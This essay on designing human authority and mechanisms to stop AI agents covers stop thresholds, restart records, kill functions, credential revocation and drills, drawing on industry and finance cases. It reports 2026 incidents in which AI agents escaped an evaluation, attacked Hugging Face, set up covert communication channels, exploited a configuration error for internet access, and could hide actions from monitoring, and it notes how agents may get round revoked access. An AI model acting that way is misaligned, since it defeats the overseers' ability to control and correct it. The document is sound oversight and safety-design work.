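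The company can discourage defensive refusals by planting legitimate transfers that look odd, such as a genuine change of bank account, and counting how many each reviewer refuses. Reviewers should also be able to pass doubtful cases to a colleague without a mark against them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to appraise performance, and that a measure can lose its value once people are judged by it. Airports accept some of that risk when they send low scorers for retraining. A company that does the same should tell reviewers in advance what it records and what consequences each result can have. It should also check the queue for problems before it blames a reviewer. If all 12 reviewers miss the same kind of fault, the problem is more likely that the screen doesn't show the evidence or that six minutes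 is too short to check it.

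## Who may stop the system, and how is that authority written down?

If all 12 payment reviewers keep missing the same fault, someone should halt the agent until the company has found out why. The supervisor is better placed to do this than a reviewer because she watches the whole system. A reviewer who refuses transfers doesn't halt the agent, which also makes payments that never reach her. But halting the agent delays hundreds of payments, and the supervisor's manager may object, so the supervisor needs to know in advance that the decision is hers.

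Organisations often take the authority to stop a system for granted. The European Union briefing on oversight lists the belief that operators have the authority to decide as a flawed assumption. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure, but having a button doesn't establish who may press it without asking. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, or human review can become a compliance exercise.

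### What the document should contain

One page is enough for the payments agent, as long as it settles these points:

| Point | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Holder and deputies | The payments supervisor and two deputies, by name, with a rota for every hour the agent runs |
| Scope | All the agent's payments, including those inside its envelope, or any part of them |
| Triggers that oblige a stop | A payment to an account nobody can trace, an unapproved change to a supplier's bank details, or a gap in the log |
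| Triggers that permit a stop | Anything else that makes serious harm likely enough in the holder's judgment |
| Prior approval | None, and nobody may order the holder to wait |
| Protection | No effect on pay, appraisal or targets for a stop in good faith, even if nothing was wrong |
| People to inform | The accountable owner and the head of finance within 15 minutes, and affected suppliers the same day |
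| Restart | A named person in the risk department, who records the reason |

The written authority should name a person, because the night shift can't tell whom to call from a title such as "head of payments". US federal regulations for offshore drilling (eCFR) require each facility to identify one person with "ultimate work authority". All personnel must know who that is, including when the responsibility passes to someone else.

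The document needs to require the supervisor to stop the system in specified cases and also permit her to stop it on her own judgment. The requirement protects her when the pressure to continue is greatest, since she can point to the rule. She needs the permission as well because the rule can cover only faults that someone foresaw.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an obligatory trigger of this kind. The company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But the rule gives this duty to three teams without specifying who decides if the security team wants to pause and the research team considers the alarm false.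 Naming one holder of the authority to pause would remove that ambiguity.

Ghanem adds that the power to stop the AI system must be outside it, because an attacker who has corrupted the underlying model may also have corrupted every check that runs on it. An automatic watchdog can trigger the stop, but a person must still set its thresholds and be accountable for them.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

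Let p be the chance of harm if the agent continues, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the cost of the stop:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a stop costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $2 million, the threshold for stopping is a 2.5 per cent chance of harm (50,000/2,000,000). Above that, the supervisor should halt the agent even if she thinks it is very probably working properly.

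This threshold assumes that the stop prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share s, because some of the money has already gone, the threshold rises to C/(s × H). With half the money gone, it is 5 per cent. A cheaper stop lowers the threshold. If the supervisor can prevent the same harm by suspending only transfers to new accounts, at a cost of $5,000, she should do so at a risk of 0.25 per cent.

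Most justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If the supervisor always stopped the system at a risk of exactly 2.5 per cent, on average 39 of every 40 stops would prevent nothing. The 40 stops would cost $2 million, the same as the one harm they prevented. A manager who treats the other 39 as mistakes is wrongly judging her by the outcome instead of the risk at the time.

Nobody can tell a 2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk by looking at a dashboard, so the accountable owner should do the calculation beforehand and turn it into triggers for stopping the system. Suppose 10 per cent of recorded cases in which three suppliers' bank details changed within an hour were fraud. That is well above 2.5 per cent, so three such changes in an hour should oblige the supervisor to stop the system.

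The rule is less helpful where people can't agree on a price for a harm such as a death. It also needs care where stopping is dangerous. If a hospital halts a system that schedules urgent scans, C includes the harm to patients who wait longer.

### How targets and blame raise the threshold

The supervisor doesn't pay the $50,000 or the $2 million. What she stands to lose personally may lead her to a very different threshold. Let t be what a stop costs her through a missed target, b the cost to her of being blamed for a needless stop, and h what she loses if the harm occurs. Stopping is in her own interest when

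p × h > t + (1 − p) × b, or p > (t + b)/(h + b)

With some invented but plausible amounts, her threshold changes like this:

| Whose costs count | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|
| The company's | 2.5% |
| Hers, if a missed target costs her $2,000 and the harm costs her $10,000 | 20% |
| The same, if blame for a needless stop costs her another $1,000 | 27% |
| The same, if the company would trace only half of such harms to her | 50% |

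At a 10 per cent risk, continuing costs the company $200,000 on average, four times the cost of a stop. The supervisor would still let the agent run in all three lower rows. Even a careful and honest supervisor could do so, and more training in recognising faults would not change her incentives.

Protection from penalty works by bringing t and b down to zero. A target should therefore exclude the hours when the agent was halted, because a promise not to punish stops means little if the supervisor loses her bonus anyway. If she loses nothing by stopping, she might stop too readily. Offshore drilling companies don't seem greatly worried about this. Hurwitz, an offshore safety lawyer, noted that none of the companies that commented on the proposed US stop-work rule raised concerns about misuse by disgruntled employees. They had good reason to mention it if it worried them.

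Raising h, the supervisor's own loss when harm occurs, would also lower her threshold, but it has side effects. Many employers ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which also lets the employer hold them accountable after an accident. A supervisor who expects punishment for failing to stop may claim she never saw the warning, and the company then loses information it needs to prevent the next failure.

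### Why someone else should restart the system

While the agent is off, invoices pile up and colleagues ask when it will be back. The supervisor who stopped it may restart it early to make the interruption look small, or keep it off too long to show that she was right. A second person should decide when to restart it, because they have less reason to do either. That person should not belong to the payments team, since every hour of delay hurts the team's targets.

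Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless stop costs $50,000 here, while a premature restart risks $2 million. The offshore rules likewise let anyone stop work in imminent danger, but only the person with ultimate work authority may let it resume, and someone must document that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

A useful restart record includes the cause of the fault, what has changed, how the change was tested and which limits apply at first. If the cause is unknown, the record should include that too, because the risk is at least as high as when the agent stopped.

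Events at OpenAI in July 2026 show why the cause matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the company's restructuring, summarises OpenAI's account of how its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 July, before the attack, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Rebuilding the service had also wiped an improvised message board that supposedly isolated agents were using to communicate, but they found another channel three days later. Recording "server patched" as the reason for restarting would have been accurate, but it would not have explained what the agents had been doing on the server.

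### Stop powers in industry, car making and medicine

Offshore workers have one of the clearest stop powers. US rules give all personnel the authority to stop work, or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal". The power covers conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, so it would not extend to a fraudulent payment. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge makes sure the work stops safely and in an orderly way. Employers must explain the procedure to new staff and review it at safety meetings.

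*Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022) describes the form of stop work authority that the United Steelworkers union wants in its members' contracts. Under those terms, work stays stopped until someone has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The guide draws on a process that the union and managers developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

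Toyota's line-stop cord works more gradually. A worker who notices a defect pulls the cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, which makes it easier for a worker to act on a slight suspicion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, because an alarm brings help first and leads to a stop unless someone resolves it. However, an AI agent can do a great deal in 30 minutes, so the delay is a bigger concern than it is with a loose bolt on a car.

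In clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee examines the interim results, which the sponsor and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor usually decides. After such a recommendation in 1989, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients two heart drugs because more people were dying on them than on a placebo.

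These committees usually agree on statistical limits before they see any data, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level will wrongly indicate an effect in 5 per cent of trials. With five equally spaced tests, the figure is about 14 per cent. Similarly, a supervisor who watches 20 indicators every hour needs mandatory triggers that are harder to set off than those for a supervisor who checks a single figure each week.

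| | Who can call for a stop | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore stop-work right | Anyone on the facility | Work stops at once, and one named person decides on the restart | People may be afraid to use it |
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | The line stops unless the problem is solved quickly | Harm continues during the delay |
| Data monitoring committee | The committee | The sponsor usually decides | The sponsor can refuse |

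The offshore version is the best model for a fast agent because the stop doesn't wait for anybody's agreement. Like the clinical committee, the payments supervisor should get her data without relying on the people who want the project to continue.

### How often do people use these powers?

People stop work often when stopping is an ordinary part of the job. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of a water utility in which a researcher rode along with six maintenance crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Workers who travelled alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew.

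The workers didn't see most of these decisions as being about safety. They handed a job over because another crew had better equipment or more people, or because the work would outlast their shift. They didn't have to persuade anyone, and the dispatchers expected some jobs to come back. One worker said that when he stopped work because he felt unsafe, his colleagues took him seriously.

Formal procedures had much less effect. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Nearly all the crews considered some checklist items impossible to meet. Stopping would not have helped, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions with the same tools.

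The study covers one organisation, and the frequent stops it reports don't show that workers would halt an urgent job. When customers had no water and no other crew was free, the crews kept going. They were also reluctant to leave an open hole in the ground. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers another way to complete the job that they can arrange themselves. For the payments agent, two accountants should be ready to pay urgent suppliers by hand, so that the supervisor can stop the agent without leaving those suppliers unpaid.

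In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) concluded from ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry that whether people stop work depends on social, technical and procedural conditions as well as their own willingness. Written authority helped, but it needed support from the rest of the workplace.

Fear is a common reason people don't use their authority to stop work. Safety and Health Magazine's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they used it. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, lists as reasons being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues who have always done the work that way. In a National Academies Press publication on an offshore safety workshop, one speaker said that workers in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority.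 That was one person's impression, but it suggests that workers can have a legal right to stop work and still habitually obey.

A count of stops is therefore hard to interpret. If the payments supervisor never halts the agent in a year, the agent may have worked well or she may have been afraid to halt it. Recorded drills help distinguish the two, particularly if they include a false alarm and the company can see how her manager reacts.

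### Who can halt a model at OpenAI?

At an AI laboratory, a stop may delay a product worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's most explicit power to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).

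The company's directors must also consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is meant to take lost profit out of C in the threshold rule. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders don't know when the requirement applies.

These terms are more binding than an ordinary company policy because OpenAI agreed to them with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The terms mention halting a release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. The committee also oversees model development, and "measures" might include halting training, but the announcement doesn't specify this.

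According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, provides for stopping further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Violating the newer framework can lead to penalties in California, but it omits the provision on stopping development. The stronger promise is therefore easier for OpenAI to change. In a separate statement, OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient.

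### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI used its power to stop after the Hugging Face attack, when it suspended work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided on each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

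A second concern was Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run beyond the two-week pause and restarted it on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place. Neither this post nor the one from August names the person or committee that ordered the pause or approved the restart.

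KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environment. They found ways out, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that this led to software patches and tighter network restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This restart record is much better than "server patched" because it includes an attempt to make the fault happen again. However, OpenAI did not publish it until 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

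Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved a release, the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 versions did name who made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards, giving it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

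The case for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival carries on. In the threshold formula, s is then small, and if a pause prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2.5 to 25 per cent. But every laboratory can make the same calculation, and then none of them pauses. The argument is also much weaker for accidents inside a company. If one of Anthropic's agents is about to break out of a test environment, stopping it prevents the harm whatever competitors do. Anthropic still pauses work in such cases, and in August 2026 it reported that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

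The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made internal councils responsible for approving responses to dangerous capabilities. A council can bring in more expertise than a single official, but it is poorly suited to ordering an emergency stop unless one member can act before the others meet. The framework is company policy, and the company can revise it.

### What can outsiders check?

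Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed, but they usually can't order it to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

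In September, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. Like a clinical monitoring committee, these evaluators could see evidence before management had filtered it. Their advice to stop would carry more weight if the company also had to publish its reasons for rejecting it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

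### Can an internal power withstand commercial pressure?

The best evidence that an AI company's oversight committee can delay a model comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. These delays are more informative than the public pauses because no public scandal forced the committee to act. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed when they happened, how long they lasted or what they cost.

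Critics doubt that the committee has enough independence. Delaware's terms require the nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only such director. It also found no public evidence of dedicated staff for overseeing the company, although the committee's members are part-time.

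A committee can't stop what it doesn't know about. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the earlier board was not confident it was properly informed, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. That board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned in less than a week. Musk's side argued that Altman's return weakened the board's control over the mission. The episode concerned dismissing a chief executive, a far more drastic step than delaying a model, but a director who remembers it may hesitate to do either.

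The 2026 pauses don't settle the dispute, because OpenAI began the first one after Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly and to the police. By then, continuing also carried a commercial risk. A harder test came on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Nothing public shows that commercial pressure influenced them, and they may have underestimated the danger. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee.

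Even a company with a sincere safety committee may set its threshold too high if other people bear most of the harm. If outsiders bore nine-tenths of the $2 million loss in the earlier example, a company that counted only its own share would stop at 25 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. Liability for the full damage would correct this, as would directors who actually considered only the mission.

OpenAI has to publish an annual report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain recommends that the first one disclose when and how the committee required safety measures or delayed a model. Readers could judge whether the committee could use this power under pressure only if the report also included the occasions when someone considered a stop and OpenAI carried on.

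## How is a stop built so that it works in time?

A supervisor with clear authority to halt an agent can use it promptly and still be too late to prevent most of the damage. Time to halt runs from the start of a fault until the system stops acting. It has four parts: someone or something detects the fault, a person or a rule decides to stop, the stop takes effect, and it reaches every copy of the agent and every queued job.

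Consider an agent that updates a company's customer records 120 times a minute. At 10:00 it starts to replace correct addresses with wrong ones, and at 10:16 it stops. If it works at full speed until the end, it makes 1,920 wrong changes:

| Part | What happens | Time | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An employee notices odd addresses and calls the supervisor | 9 minutes | 1,080 |
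| Decision | The supervisor checks some records and decides to stop | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Execution | The stop takes effect on the main agent | 1 minute | 120 |
| Spread | The stop reaches the other copies and the queued jobs | 1 minute | 120 |

Suppose the company can repair 100 wrong addresses without much trouble. The agent makes 600 changes while the supervisor decides, so neither an instant alarm nor a better stop button would keep the errors within that limit. Execution and spread, the stages a better stop button would improve, account for only 240 of the changes.

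The company could limit the agent to 6 changes a minute, which allows 96 in 16 minutes. But a job of 10,000 records would then take nearly 28 hours instead of 83 minutes. Or software could stop the agent within 50 seconds, the time the agent takes to make 100 changes. Those 50 seconds must cover all four parts, so if the stop takes 20 seconds to reach every copy, the software has only 30 seconds to detect the fault and act.

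Detection can take far longer than nine minutes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a report that OpenAI confirmed its models' role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face about ten days after the break-in.

A single action can do all the harm before anyone can react. The database deletion that Jarmak describes took nine seconds, according to the person who reported it. No supervisor could have stopped it in time, so actions like that need approval beforehand.

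### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it could not stop a faulty program quickly, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The old function also no longer had the counter that detected when an order was complete.

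When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight had evidence of the fault well before the market opened at 9:30 and the harm began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

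Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits for each account, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology team therefore looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

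The loss depended more on the missing decision to disconnect the system than on slow detection. Removing the new code might have been a reasonable experiment if the system had already been disconnected. Knight's staff needed a rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards.

An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. Those positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

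### Kill functions in European trading rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues.

The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise it can't cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling everyone's. Similarly, giving each AI agent its own login lets a supervisor stop one agent without stopping the others. If ten agents share a login, blocking it stops all ten, and she may hesitate because nine of them are working properly.

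Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because completed trades can't be cancelled this way and the router would have sent new orders. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself and managing the remaining orders and positions.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, allows a firm to use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset. But if a firm runs eight systems and one employee needs a minute to switch off each, the last one trades for eight minutes after the decision. A script that operates all eight switches together removes most of that delay.

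Some firms rent their trading algorithms from outside providers. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that these firms should be able to suspend or end trading without the provider's consent or help. A company that rents an AI agent should also be able to stop it without the vendor, for example by blocking it at the company's own bank or network.

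### A stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

The weakest kind of stop is a message telling the agent to stop. It works only if the agent reads the message and obeys, and an agent that is stuck in a loop or following hostile instructions may do neither. A stronger stop takes away what the agent needs to act. The company cancels the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to access other systems) and cuts its network connection. The agent may keep running, but it can no longer use systems such as the customer database.

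The stop software should run on infrastructure the agent can't alter, under a separate administrator account. Staff can test this separation by trying to change the stop's settings with the agent's own credentials, and the attempt should fail. The software should have no power except to block. If it could also make payments or edit records, anyone who broke into it could do much more than interrupt work.

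Cancelling the agent's main credential may leave other routes open. Jarmak points out that an agent can sometimes take on another role, retrieve a stored key or ask a helper service to act on its behalf, so a list of its tools understates what it can reach. Some services also accept a temporary access token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. With a token that lasts an hour, the customer-records agent could make 7,200 more changes after the stop. A five-minute token would limit this to 600, and a database that checks each request against a list of cancelled tokens could refuse the agent's next request.

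A stop also has to cover the agent's sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Suppose the agent has started four sub-agents and scheduled a clean-up for 3 a.m. If the sub-agents have their own credentials and the clean-up runs under the scheduler's, all five can still run after the supervisor blocks the agent. The company can prevent this by letting the agent start sub-agents and schedule jobs only through software that records each one and ties its access to the agent's. If 12 copies of an agent each make 10 changes a minute and the stop misses even one copy for an hour, that copy makes 600 more wrong changes.

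A technique from distributed computing can block requests from copies of an agent that nobody knows about. Jarmak describes it for work that passes from one agent to another, where the old agent may keep working because nobody notified it of the change. Each period of authority gets a number, every request carries that number, and the database rejects requests with an old one. A supervisor could stop a whole group of agents by raising the number, and the database would then reject any requests that forgotten copies still sent. This protection covers only systems that check the number, so an outgoing e-mail server that doesn't check it would still send the agent's messages.

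### When the gate itself fails

A gate depends on other software, which can break. If the gate then lets actions through, it has failed open, and if it blocks them, it has failed closed. Failing open is dangerous partly because work continues normally and nobody notices the failure.

Jarmak describes a check in her own systems that was supposed to prevent an agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault. When a program that the check relied on was missing, the check stopped blocking changes. She recorded this in the project's documentation and did not count the installed check as protection. One case can't show how often gates fail this way. She concludes that nobody knows whether a gate works until the team that uses it has tested it.

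Her test is to disable each thing the gate depends on, one at a time, and see whether a rejected action can still go ahead. The team should also try expired approvals, requests that time out and other routes to the same action. These tests belong in an isolated copy of the system, because a gate that failed one in live use would let the harmful action through.

Owners can make blocking the default by giving the agent short-lived permission. For example, separate software could renew the agent's permission every 30 seconds, only while the gate, the log and the monitor all respond. If any of them fails, the permission runs out without anyone having to act. The database must enforce the expiry, since an agent that checks its own permission might ignore the result. At 120 changes a minute, the agent could make at most 60 more changes after a failure.

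When a gate that fails closed is out of service, the agent can do nothing useful. Even a gate that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If this happens on a busy afternoon, someone will want to bypass the gate. The European trading rules offer a reasonable model for exceptions. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

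### Safe states and staged stops

After a stop, the system should be in a safe state, where it does no further harm. That state depends on the system's job. For an agent that sorts e-mail, it means doing nothing. For the payments agent, it means that no new transfers leave, prepared transfers stay on hold, and staff can see which transfers the bank has already received. If they can't see this, an accountant who pays urgent suppliers by hand could pay some of them twice.

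For some systems, an abrupt stop is dangerous. A trading system may buy shares and then sell a related contract to limit the loss if prices fall. If it stops between the two steps, the firm holds the shares without that protection. Switching off a pump that delivers a vital drug may likewise harm the patient. The pump's safe state might be the last dose rate that a clinician set, with an alarm to call for help, so failing closed should mean falling back to that rate rather than cutting off the drug.

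Such systems need to be stopped in stages. The stop first blocks new work. Separate software then has a fixed time to complete or reverse the steps already under way. People or a simpler system take over anything that must continue, and the stop withdraws the agent's remaining access. European trading rules similarly require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA mentions gradual procedures that limit this risk.

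The agent should not manage its own orderly shutdown. If its judgment is faulty or an attacker controls it, a grace period gives it more time to do harm. The trading firm should therefore have another system or a trader handle the open positions.

A staged stop also lengthens the time to halt. If the customer-records agent works in batches of 50 and the stop lets it finish the current batch, it can make up to 50 more wrong changes, which is half of the 100 the company can tolerate. Batches of ten would reduce that maximum to ten. A better option is a database feature that applies either a whole batch or none of it. The supervisor can then cut the agent off at any moment, and the database discards the unfinished batch.

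The work should therefore be designed so that an abrupt stop is safe. An agent that moves records to a new system, for example, should copy and check all of them before it deletes any originals. If someone halts it during copying, the company has duplicates to remove but has lost nothing.

### Automatic triggers and false stops

Automatic triggers save time because software can detect a fault and act on it without waiting for a person. The European trading rules require a system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy and stay off until a designated employee switches it on again. Such a limit restricts the damage even if nobody notices the fault.

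The difficulty is choosing what to count. A limit of 100 changes would stop the customer-records agent every 50 seconds in normal work, so the trigger should count something that rarely happens when the agent works properly, such as a new address that doesn't match the customer's request. At Knight, a useful count would have been shares traded beyond what the customer had ordered. One part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

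Even a good trigger will sometimes stop a healthy system. A monitor that checks the agent once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 checks of a healthy system, it causes about 1.4 needless stops a day. At the $50,000 per stop assumed earlier for the payments agent, that would cost about $72,000 a day. Limiting needless stops to one a month would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 43,000 checks.

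Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the number of false stops, but it would add two minutes of delay, enough time for 240 changes at full speed. It would also prevent fewer false stops than it appears to, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there a minute later.

Slowing the agent down is often a better first response than stopping it. Suppose software cuts the customer-records agent to 2 changes a minute after 30 seconds of suspicious behaviour and alerts the supervisor. The agent makes 60 changes before the slowdown and 31 in the remaining 15 and a half minutes. The total of 91 is within the company's limit, even though the supervisor responds no faster. If the alarm was false, the agent has only worked more slowly for a few minutes. Slowing the agent doesn't suit actions where a single error is disastrous, because it could still make one at the lower speed.

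The accountable owner should approve the thresholds, since each one is a choice between needless stops and harm that gets through. Neither the agent nor the team that depends on its output should be able to change them. Engineers will be tempted to raise a threshold temporarily after repeated false stops, so every change should have a name, a reason and an expiry date attached. ESMA considers it good practice for trading firms to think about retesting after they change thresholds, alert triggers or kill-switch logic.

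Attackers can also use triggers to cause disruption. If three changes to suppliers' bank details within an hour halt the payments agent, an outsider who learns this could send three plausible requests and stop the company's payments. The damage is much smaller if the trigger suspends only transfers to new accounts.

### Stop drills

In a stop drill, staff cause a harmless fault and halt the system as they would in an emergency. They might have the payments agent send one-cent transfers between two of the company's own accounts, then see how long the transfers continue. The drill should include a sub-agent and a scheduled job, because a stop is likely to miss these. Some drills should take place at night, with the supervisor unavailable or her usual screen switched off.

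Staff should record when the fault began, when the alarm appeared, when someone ordered the stop and when the last transfer went out. These times show which part of the process needs work. The time of the last transfer should come from the bank's records, not from the agent's report that it has stopped. Jarmak also recommends counting failed stops, interventions that came too late, and the time lost before someone with real control became involved.

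If staff know about a drill in advance, they will watch for the fault, and the company will learn little about how well they normally detect faults. The company should therefore run some drills without warning the supervisor, but it should tell the bank and whoever must clean up afterwards.

The slowest drill matters more than the average when setting the agent's speed limit. If the customer-records agent can make at most 100 wrong changes before it is stopped, and five drills take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20 minutes, the average of 8 minutes would allow 12 changes a minute. At that speed, the agent would make 240 wrong changes if a stop took 20 minutes again, so the limit has to be 5 a minute.

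The European trading rules require firms to test their business continuity arrangements, which include shutting down an algorithm, at least once a year. Firms must also test each year that their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. It is sensible to run stop drills under that load too, since Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

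A yearly stop drill is probably too rare for an AI agent that changes every few weeks. If a supervisor and two deputies take turns, each would practise only once in three years, whereas quarterly drills would let each practise at least once a year. No study establishes the best interval. A change to the agent's access, its helpers or the stop itself is a good reason for an extra drill, because it can break a stop that worked the month before.

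A badly run drill can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill plan should therefore include removing the test data and checking that it is gone before normal work resumes.

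## What does a complete gate look like?

The first gate described here is a constructed example. A health insurer uses an AI system to process 4,000 claims a day from patients seeking reimbursement for treatment. The system pays 3,600 of them and proposes to deny 400. The insurer holds only the proposed denials for human review, because a wrongful payment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful denial leaves a patient with a bill they may never contest. A proposal to pay only part of a claim counts as a denial. Since no reviewer sees the payments, the insurer's finance staff audit a random sample of them.

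### Staffing and the order of work

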